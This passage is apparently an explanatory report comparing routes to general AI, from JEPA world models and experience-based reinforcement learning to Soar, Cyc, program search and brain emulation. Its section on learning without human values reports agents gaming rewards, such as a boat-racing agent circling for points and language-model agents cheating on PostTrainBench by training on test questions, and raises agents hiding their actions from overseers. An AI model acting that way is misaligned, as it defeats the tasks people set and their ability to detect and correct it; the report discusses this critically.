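The prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, much as it does for language models. A formula fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the 4-billion and 8-billion models to within about 0.0006 on recordings of a real robot, where the error was a little over 0.2. Abilities in simulated kitchens appeared in a sensible order. Models could move an arm to a target after about 10²⁰ FLOP of training, and could do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They began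 to get around obstacles at about 10²¹, and no model could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model did better on average than the smaller ones. Zholus and colleagues also tested two vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements directly.

| Task | RoboJEPA (8 billion parameters) | π₀-FAST | π₀.₅ |
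|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

RoboJEPA's 27% is not a decline from V-JEPA 2's 65% to 80%, because RoboJEPA got only one photograph, of the final state, and had to work out the intermediate steps itself. The comparison with the other models is harder to interpret. They had extra training on data from this type of robot, but the word "lift" rarely appeared in it, which may explain their failures. Still, the models that follow written instructions did best on the hardest task, which does not fit well with the idea that language is a distraction from learning to act.

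### Can text prediction produce a world model?

Researchers can partly test LeCun's claim by looking for a model of the world inside a network trained only to predict sequences. Transformer describes two such studies, which had opposite results.

In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next token in lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a grid. They did not show it the board or give it the rules. The network still learned a working model of this very simple world. Its internal activity represented the state of the board, and it used this representation to choose its moves. This use is important because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

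The other study trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The models learned to predict the directions almost perfectly, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' internal representations, it was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. High accuracy on ordinary trips had concealed these errors. A system that relied on such a map might do well until a closed street forced it to find a detour.

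Predicting text can produce a world model, so the strongest version of LeCun's claim is wrong. The weaker claim that good predictions do not guarantee a coherent model still holds. Othello may have been an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas text about the physical world leaves out far more information.

But JEPA has the same weakness. In Klindt and colleagues' experiment, the encoding failed to recover the angles of a two-jointed arm when the data came from goal-directed movement. Tech Times also reports that current world models proved brittle on a separate benchmark from LeCun's group. In both approaches, a network can learn enough to predict its usual data without learning how the world works in general. Switching from text to video gives the network information that text lacks, but it does not solve that problem.

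The Othello and New York studies both used networks trained for a single purpose, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models, which were trained on far more varied data, including images.

### Scarce data and short predictions

Text was available on the internet in enormous quantities, but recordings of actions and their consequences were not. Some start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to the small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

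RoboJEPA shows how early a shortage of robot data can limit progress. Its largest training run used about a sixth of the compute that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022, yet according to the fitted formula, its error is within about 3% of the minimum. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data rather than just larger models.

V-JEPA 2 learns most of what it needs from ordinary video and uses robot data only to connect what it has learned to actions. Odyssey takes a similar approach with a model that generates pixels. It trained Odyssey-3 on internet video, simulations and recordings of video games that include the players' key presses. According to Inc. Russia, the company says that a controller based on the model learned to operate robotic arms from a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the arms recovered from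 failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. If independent tests confirm this, it would weaken the argument that robots need JEPA in particular. There is reason to wait for those tests. Odyssey reported a score of 66.1 on a physics benchmark, but software had picked the best of eight videos for each problem, and the average without that selection was 63.4.

Video is also expensive to process. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’* that Odyssey's previous model needed one Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, for each user.

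Planning further ahead is difficult even with plenty of data. The predictor has to use its own output as the input for the next step, so small errors accumulate. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible movements at each step, there are ten one-step plans but 10 billion ten-step plans.

RoboJEPA made some progress on the accumulation of errors. At first, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. The original training had the predictor continue from its own output for only two steps. When Zholus and colleagues increased this to ten near the end of training and added sharper images, performance improved steadily with compute. The lowest error the fitted formula allows also fell, so that limit depends partly on the training method.

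Ten steps at several movements per second still cover only a few seconds. Supporters hope that hierarchical planning, which breaks a large goal into smaller ones, will extend the method to tasks such as launching a product in a new market. None of the robot experiments tested anything like such a task, and it is not obvious how the method would apply, since V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA both need a photograph of the goal. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting future world models to language models so that people can describe goals in words.

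## Can a machine become generally intelligent from its own experience?

JEPA learns mostly from recorded video. Richard Sutton and David Silver think a generally intelligent system will have to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, helped found modern reinforcement learning. Silver, his former doctoral student, led DeepMind's work on it from 2013 to 2026.

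### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a system can become competent at many human tasks by imitating people, but they doubt that imitation alone can take it far beyond that level. One reason is the shortage of useful human data. The more fundamental reason is that human data can't contain a proof nobody has found, and human raters can't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. A system trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but training it on more text from that period would not have led it to quantum mechanics.

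"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes four changes to AI agents. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience, lasting years, instead of many separate conversations. It would act on the world directly, for example by running laboratory equipment. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, so a tutoring agent would be rewarded for a student's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of its lesson plan. It would also plan by predicting the effects of its own actions, without having to reason in human language.

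Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nature*. AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more through trial and error. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take a system well past its human examples. But AlphaProof needed those examples to get started, as DeepSeek-R1 needed its pretraining, so neither shows that a system could do without human data altogether.

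### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A backgammon player makes dozens of moves and gets one result, so it is hard to know which moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, handles this by comparing each prediction with the next one. The agent keeps an estimate V(*s*) of the future reward it can expect from each situation *s*, and corrects the estimate after every step:

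V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *s′* is the situation it has reached. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step size α determines how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and the agent values its current position at 0.5. It makes a move, receives no reward and reaches a position that it values at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the earlier position now looks worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the old estimate was too low by 0.22. With α = 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of that error, raising the estimate from 0.5 to 0.522 before the game ends. If the second position's value stayed at 0.8, repeated visits would bring the first position's value close to 0.72.

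A win first raises the value of the positions just before it, and over many games the increase spreads back to earlier ones. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon combined this rule with a neural network and reached master level at backgammon. The brain's dopamine system seems to work in much the same way. According to Transformer, researchers realised this only years after Sutton and Andrew Barto had worked out the mathematics.

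### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Silver's team introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). During training, AlphaZero played against itself as follows:

1. A search program follows a line of play from the current position. It prefers moves that have led to high values so far, and moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried.
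2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the average for every move on the way there.
3. After 800 such lines, the program makes a move, usually one that the search visited often.
4. After the game, the training program adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's visit counts and its values towards the actual result.

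If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 but 480 of the search's 800 visits went to that move, the new target is 0.6. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so copying its choices improves the network, which then improves the next search. Unlike TD learning, which corrects each value towards the next estimate, AlphaZero corrects its values towards the final result.

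In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of Google's specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, winning 155 and losing six.

Games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so the program can look ahead and predict each move's effect without error, and it can play millions of games quickly and safely. The winner is always clear, and self-play always supplies an opponent of about the right strength. A business negotiation has none of these advantages. DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model of each game, so its search no longer needed the rules, but it still practised on a perfect copy of the game with a clear score. Silver and Sutton concede that such agents "did not leap the gap" between closed problems in a simulator and open-ended ones in reality.

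### A learning rule discovered by a machine

People designed both TD learning and AlphaZero's training procedure. The 2025 *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Oh, Kemaev, Silver and colleagues, reports a method that automated part of that design work.

The DiscoRL method trains a neural network, the meta-network, to act as the learning rule for agents. Many agents play different games while the meta-network takes in their actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for them to learn from. An outer training process then measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network to give more useful targets. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. The agents also output some numbers that the researchers gave no meaning. During training, these came to predict useful things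 such as large upcoming rewards.

The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and the second, Disco103, came from 103 environments. Both worked in games that weren't used to discover them, and Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It also improved as they added more varied environments. This is a more general achievement than winning at chess because the rule carries over to new games, although each new agent still has to learn its game from scratch.

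An independent test was less favourable to Disco103. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, an algorithm that DeepMind researchers had designed by hand a decade earlier. The table shows average scores over five agents; higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
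| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six games, but Gaspard's conditions were far from those in the *Nature* paper, with small networks, numerical game data instead of images, and 4 million steps per agent instead of 200 million. The results show that the discovered rule isn't better everywhere, but they don't refute the paper. The rule was also discovered in single-player settings, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats its behaviour alongside a teammate who is also learning as an open question.

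### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

An agent with years of experience would need continual learning, the ability to keep gaining new skills without losing old ones. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded the AI research startup Core Automation, agrees with Hassabis that current systems lack this ability, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

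Neural networks forget because they store many skills in the same parameters. Training on a new task changes whichever parameters reduce the error on that task, even if an old skill depends on them, and that error doesn't measure the damage to the old skill. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

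A common remedy is replay, in which the agent stores past experience and keeps training on it. But old experience can be misleading after the world changes. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested this by reversing the controls in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. At first Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the switch. When Luo matched the sizes of their replay memories, DQN led by 0.090, and when DQN's memory was emptied at the switch, DQN led by 0.315. Most of Disco103's apparent advantage came from DQN still training on stale data.

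Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. They tested it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model.

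One cause is that training gradually removes the variety in the network's random starting parameters. Some units stop responding to any input, and others come to duplicate each other. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to new random values. This preserves the network's ability to learn but doesn't stop it from forgetting what it has learned. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood addressed a different part of the problem with algorithms that learn from each experience once, as it happens, without a replay memory. Both methods are advances, but the experiments used image sets, games and simulated robots, which fall far short of a lifetime of varied experience.

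### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, makes the largest bet on learning from experience. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The British government's venture fund has invested in Ineffable and also promises it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). Google Cloud will supply the company with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

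The plan goes further than the 2025 paper, which left room for some human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own actions, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company, so they have a strong incentive to make the plan sound ambitious.

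One precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only from self-play and in 2017 won 89 of 100 games against an earlier version that had started from human games. The two systems differed in other ways too, but the result at least shows that the best Go player did not need human games. It is a big step from Go to all knowledge. Go's rules fit on a page, while a system that ignores the written record of science would have to rediscover an enormous amount before it found anything new.

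Ineffable has no product, and the case for it rests on its staff's earlier work. Silver led AlphaZero, and Junhyuk Oh, DiscoRL's first author, now leads reinforcement learning at the company.

### OaK and Keen Technologies

Sutton's own design is OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", which he presented in 2025. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches a door. An OaK agent would build up its abilities in a repeating cycle:

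1. It constructs a feature, meaning something it can detect in its experience, such as an open door.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns to predict what will happen if it carries out the option.
5. It plans with those predictions, so that one step in a plan can cover many small movements.

Each parameter would also have its own learned step size, so the agent could keep settled knowledge nearly fixed while changing other parameters quickly. Researchers have built versions of several of these parts separately. The complete design is still what Sutton calls a vision, and it depends on reliable continual learning in deep networks.

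John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, started Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million to pursue AGI, and Sutton joined him as a research partner the next year. Keen's work is modest compared with that goal, but it exposes practical problems that simulator scores don't show. In a 2025 talk, Carmack described a robot that played games on a real Atari console, using a camera to see the screen and motors to move the joystick. Atari research normally pauses the game while the agent computes its next move, but a real console keeps running, and Carmack found that even short delays hurt algorithms that did well in simulation. He also wanted researchers to test agents on a repeating series of games, to see whether they kept their old skills.

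### Tasks without a clear reward

All of these plans need a reward, and most human work doesn't come with one. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable signals, including costs, exam results and heart rates. They suggest another neural network could choose and combine signals to suit a user's goal. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and would be adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a great deal of independent learning.

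*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay, objects that the proposal does not explain how the network would choose between conflicting signals. The fitness agent, for instance, might find that an early run adds steps but cuts into sleep. This objection seems right, though user feedback could settle simple cases like this one. When the user can't tell which result is better, relying on feedback brings back the human judgement that the method was supposed to move beyond.

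Rewards can also come too late or too rarely. Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the matter, writes that signals of success in the real world are often infrequent, delayed or hard to interpret. In TD learning with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its full value. A γ closer to 1 gives the reward more weight, but then the agent has to work out which of thousands of actions mattered.

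Discovered learning rules do not yet reliably find rare rewards. Luo tested Disco103 on DeepSea, a puzzle in which only one exact sequence of moves earns the reward. At 12 moves, where random play would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts, Disco103 solved the puzzle in 12 of 15 runs, while DQN and another standard method each solved it in 11. None of them was reliable on longer versions. In the game Catch, however, Disco103 still learned well when Luo made the rewards anywhere from a thousand times smaller to a thousand times larger. This would help an agent that has to learn from quantities on different scales, such as heart rates and profits.

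### The shortage of worlds to learn in

AlphaZero's 44 million games would have taken people centuries. Outside a simulator, an agent has to wait for events to happen, and its mistakes can do harm. Transformer contrasts the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of learner drivers with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. The gap is enormous, although a person comes to driving with years of other experience.

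Simulators are faster than real-world practice, but they contain only what their designers include, so an agent can't discover a law of chemistry in a simulator that doesn't model chemistry. Learned world models could reduce the dependence on hand-built simulators, although current ones predict only short stretches of activity. Software partly avoids the trade-off between speed and realism, because an agent can practise on real programs at machine speed.

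Gaspard tried generating the worlds automatically. The rules and rewards of each game came from randomly set neural networks, and a screening process removed games that a simple fixed strategy could win. A learning rule trained on 16 of these games beat its untrained version on all six games in the table above, so it learned something useful even from random worlds, but it scored below DQN on all six. This was one cheap experiment, and it can't show how well the idea would work with Ineffable's budget.

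### Learning without human values

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, worries instead that the approach might succeed. In an interview with Transformer, he argues that language models pick up an approximation of human values from their training text, and that developers can adjust the models to be honest, helpful and harmless. An agent that learned only from reward would not have this starting point.

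An agent that learns from rewards can score well without doing what its designers intended. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race. It drove in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players did, even though its boat kept crashing and catching fire. Similar behaviour would matter far more in a system that ran a hospital or a power grid.

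Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. Their main reply is that people could correct a bad reward as they went along. They add that an agent could learn to recognise signs of human concern and change its behaviour, and that slow real-world experiments might limit how fast it improves. They admit that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Correcting the reward works for the boat, where anyone watching could see the fault. It works less well if the harm is hidden or happens before anyone can react, or if the agent learns to earn more reward by concealing what it does.

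The boat race is weaker evidence for Marblestone's contrast between the two kinds of system, because language models exploit badly chosen rewards too. On PostTrainBench, language-model agents cheated by training on the test questions, although their own training data included a great deal of human writing about cheating. Human text gives developers a better starting point, but it doesn't make a bad reward safe, and its influence may weaken as they add more reinforcement learning. A system trained only on its own experience would have to learn all of its regard for people from the reward, and nobody has yet shown how to write a reward that would teach it that.

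## What has come of symbolic, modular and brain-based designs?

Silver and Sutton want to build as little as possible into a machine and let it learn the rest. Researchers in an older tradition think general intelligence needs structure that people design in advance. Some write down facts and rules, some design separate memories and the links between them, and others copy the brain. They all doubt that a network with random starting parameters could learn everything it needs from data.

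### GPS, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). They wanted one program that could solve many kinds of problem, so they kept its method separate from the facts of any one problem. The program used means-ends analysis, in which it found the biggest difference between the present situation and the goal, then looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a subgoal. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent who has to take a child to nursery school thinks of the car, finds that its battery is flat and sets out to get a new one.

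Over about ten years, GPS solved logic problems and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But people did much of the thinking beforehand, because for each new kind of problem they had to describe the possible situations and actions and specify which actions reduced which differences between the current situation and the goal. On larger problems, the number of possible sequences of actions also grew too fast for the program to search.

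Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than $400 million. It aimed to build a computer that could reason over large bodies of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The engineers built machines with many processors that drew logical inferences in parallel, and wrote programs for them as sets of facts and rules. The machines worked, but faster inference didn't supply the knowledge they needed to reason about. Ordinary commercial computers also soon became fast enough to compete with them, and the project produced few applications that companies wanted.

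IQ.HSE, a site run by Russia's Higher School of Economics, presents Cyc as an American answer to the Japanese project. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had written programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb, but they stopped finding new things once they had used up the rules he gave them. He concluded that a machine needs common sense first. From 1984 his team entered it by hand in a formal language. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat called this priming a "knowledge pump" because he expected that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn by reading and to run its own experiments.

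Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms after 100 person-years of work. It later grew to 30 million rules, taking $200 million and 2,000 person-years in total, but in *Cyc* Liu finds no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent. In 1983 Lenat and his colleagues had estimated that the job would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Cyc therefore got roughly the effort its founder thought it needed, which makes it a fairer test of its hypothesis than most failed projects.

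Cyc found some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. The inference is sensible but has exceptions (one of them might have been on leave), which have exceptions of their own. More than 30 years after the project began, the company was still interviewing experts to prepare Cyc for each customer. Liu also blames the project's secrecy, which kept other researchers from testing Cyc properly. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admits he never managed to use it.

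### One decision in Soar

Newell built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and processes that stays the same from task to task while the knowledge in it changes. Working memory holds the present situation and goals. Long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), facts and past experiences. An operator is anything the agent can choose to do, such as moving an arm or recalling a fact.

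Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, uses the example of a robot picking up an object. Suppose a block lies 20 inches straight ahead. One decision cycle has five phases:

1. **Input.** Soar puts the block's position into working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel. One rule marks objects within 8 inches as close enough to pick up, and it doesn't fire. Another rule proposes moving forward, because the robot wants the block, faces it and can't yet reach it, and nothing is in the way. Further rules can rank or reject proposals.
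3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the proposals and chooses one. Here there is only one, so it selects "move forward".
4. **Application.** A rule for that operator writes a command for the motors.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the command, and the cycle starts again.

Laird puts the cycle time needed for real-time behaviour at about 50 milliseconds, and Soar achieves this even with millions of items in memory.

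Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't settle what to do, for example when the robot could leave a room by two doors and no rule ranks them. It then creates a substate, a separate workspace for choosing a door, and runs the same decision cycle there. The robot might simulate going through each door and compare where it would end up. Once it has an answer, a process called chunking traces which facts in the original situation the answer depended on and turns them into the conditions of a new rule. The next time the robot faces that choice, the new rule fires and there is no impasse. Unlike GPS, which also set subgoals, Soar keeps what it learns from solving them.

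Researchers have used Soar in more than 20 kinds of real robot. In the 1990s, a version with more than 8,000 rules flew simulated American military aircraft on every type of tactical mission. Rosie, another Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a human instructor's explanations, including the goal and legal moves of each.

Of 15 abilities that Laird thinks a general agent needs, he gives Soar full credit for eight, partial credit for five and no credit for two: a sense of self and common sense. He adds that this may be generous, since showing an ability on several tasks doesn't prove that it works on all of them. After 40 years, he writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". His main complaint is that a Soar agent can't build itself from basic knowledge into a capable agent, and that even Rosie doesn't get far without close human guidance.

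Language models can supply some of that knowledge. *CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar system for recommending products that queries a language model when it reaches an impasse and stores the answer as a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) has a language model write Soar rules from ordinary language. Both are neat solutions to hand-coding, though permanent rules are risky if the model's advice is wrong. Both also rely on a pretrained network for the hardest part, broad knowledge of the world. Ideas from systems such as Soar have also shaped today's language-model agents, and *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces the links between them.

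### NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

Wang thinks that a single logic can account for reasoning, learning and planning, if it assumes that the system never has enough knowledge or time. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) therefore treats no belief about the world as certain. It gives each belief two numbers:

frequency = w⁺/w  confidence = w/(w + 1)

Here *w* is the amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the part that supports the belief. If NARS has seen four ravens and three were black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If the next 16 are all black, the frequency rises to 19/20, or 0.95, and the confidence to 20/21, or about 0.95. The confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, so new evidence can always change the belief. To cope with limited time, NARS divides its effort among questions according to their priority, gives its best answer so far, and may improve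 on it later.

Wang's team has released several versions of NARS as open-source software, and he was still developing the theory in 2026. The published tests are small. In 2023 Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared one version with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on simple simulated tasks. They found it competitive, particularly when the same action could have different outcomes. This shows that a logic-based system can learn to act, but Q-learning dates from 1989 and the tasks were far simpler than the ones language-model agents now attempt.

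Goertzel's OpenCog is based on the opposite view, that no single method is enough. Its current version, Hyperon, keeps knowledge in a shared graph called the Atomspace, which many different algorithms can read and add to. For example, an image-recognition network might add a node for a raven it has detected. A logic program could combine this with a stored link between ravens and birds to conclude that the animal can probably fly, and a planner could then use that conclusion. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that programs in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are also part of the graph, so they can rewrite themselves and one another. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel adds a "Neural Space" through which the same programs can query a language model.

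OpenCog's stated hypothesis is that its full design would reach and then exceed human-level intelligence if run on a large enough network of computers. This is hard to test because a poor result can always be blamed on unfinished parts. *OpenCog Hyperon* mainly describes architecture and plans, and the early applications Wang lists were simple characters in virtual worlds and a small humanoid robot. Hyperon may be a good platform for combining methods, but its developers have yet to show that the combination is more general than the individual methods.

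### Searching for a short program

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2024 to build "AGI that can innovate", in the words of Y Combinator's *Ndea*. They hypothesise that people learn from very few examples because they find the rule behind them, and that present systems lack a good way to do this. The company wants to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a specification, in this case a handful of examples.

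Suppose a system has to find a program that turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and the list 1, 3, 2 into 2, 3. It has four operations: drop the first number, sort from low to high, reverse the order, and double every number. It tries the four one-step programs first, then the 16 two-step programs. The table shows some of them.

| Program | Result for 3, 1, 2 | Result for 1, 3, 2 | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
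| Drop first | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | No |
| Sort | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| Sort, then drop first | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | No |
| Drop first, then sort | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | Yes |

No other program of one or two steps fits both examples. The system can now apply the rule to a new list, turning 5, 9, 4, 7 into 4, 7, 9. It favors short programs because a long one could fit both examples by storing their answers, and would then fail on a third.

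The difficulty is that there are too many possible programs to search. If each of ten steps can use any of 100 operations, there are 10²⁰ programs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Deep learning could reduce the search. If a neural network narrowed the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain. The network's guesses serve as something like intuition, and running each program against the examples tests them.

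Ndea has a team of 15 and has published no results of its own. Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not beat the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against a strict version of that claim, although Chollet has suggested that reasoning models also do a kind of program search in words. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their purely symbolic search program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each, and that combining it with a neural system worked better than either alone.

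### Unreasonable Labs

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, such as rules, graphs or programs. Yuan Cao, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT, founded Unreasonable Labs to use it for scientific discovery. Cao compares a language model to a net that will always have small holes, however finely one weaves it. In his view, the human mind works with a graph of concepts that it keeps changing, whereas a trained model's parameters are fixed.

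Unreasonable Labs pairs language models with a map of how things in different fields relate. Scientists can inspect and edit this map. The system looks for analogies between distant fields, tests its ideas in physics simulations and designs experiments. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and has begun pilot projects with industrial partners, but its announcement included no measured results.

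Its showcase was a request for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The system proposed a layered lattice with scales like a butterfly's wing, and the company says it worked. Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design that looked passable to its journalists, who are not experts. Scientists have published papers on butterfly-inspired lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new concept. The comparison was not rigorous, but the company would have to beat that kind of baseline to show that its graph adds anything.

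Buehler told The Information that language models cannot make scientific discoveries on their own. Language models proposed AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying matrices, but a program had to test every proposal. Buehler may therefore be right that language models need help, but the symbolic part of that discovery was a scoring program, much simpler than a map of human knowledge.

### Copying the brain

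Neural networks began as a simplified copy of the brain, but some researchers, including several groups in China, want to copy much more of it. Hierarchical Temporal Memory, from the company Numenta, models a layer of cells in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Only a few of the model's cells are active at any moment, and it learns sequences continuously as data arrives, instead of in a separate training phase. This suits it to tasks such as spotting unusual readings in a stream of data, but it hasn't come close to a language model's range of abilities.

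Brain-based designs are attractive because people learn from little data and use little power. But Adam Marblestone suspects that human brains "might be better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world", such as recognising faces, rather than at learning everything. A machine for predicting how proteins fold might gain nothing from those instincts.

Whole-brain emulation is the design that follows the brain most closely. Its supporters want to scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its activity in software, which in principle would not require understanding how intelligence works. Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain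 and recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

A wiring map can be useful even though it isn't an emulation. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly map into a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rules. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation predicted which other neurons would take part in feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of its predictions. But it did not learn, and it left out the hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 10 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The team built its model from partial data because nobody has a complete wiring map of that cortex.

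Past predictions about brain simulation give reason for caution. In 2009 Henry Markram, who later launched the Human Brain Project, said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The project ended in 2023 without producing one. Researchers have had a map of the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. Wang also objects that some biological details may be impossible to copy and others unnecessary, and that it is hard to tell which are which.

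### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that 70 years of AI research had mainly shown that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods relying on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He thought that building in knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off, and that search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving with more compute.

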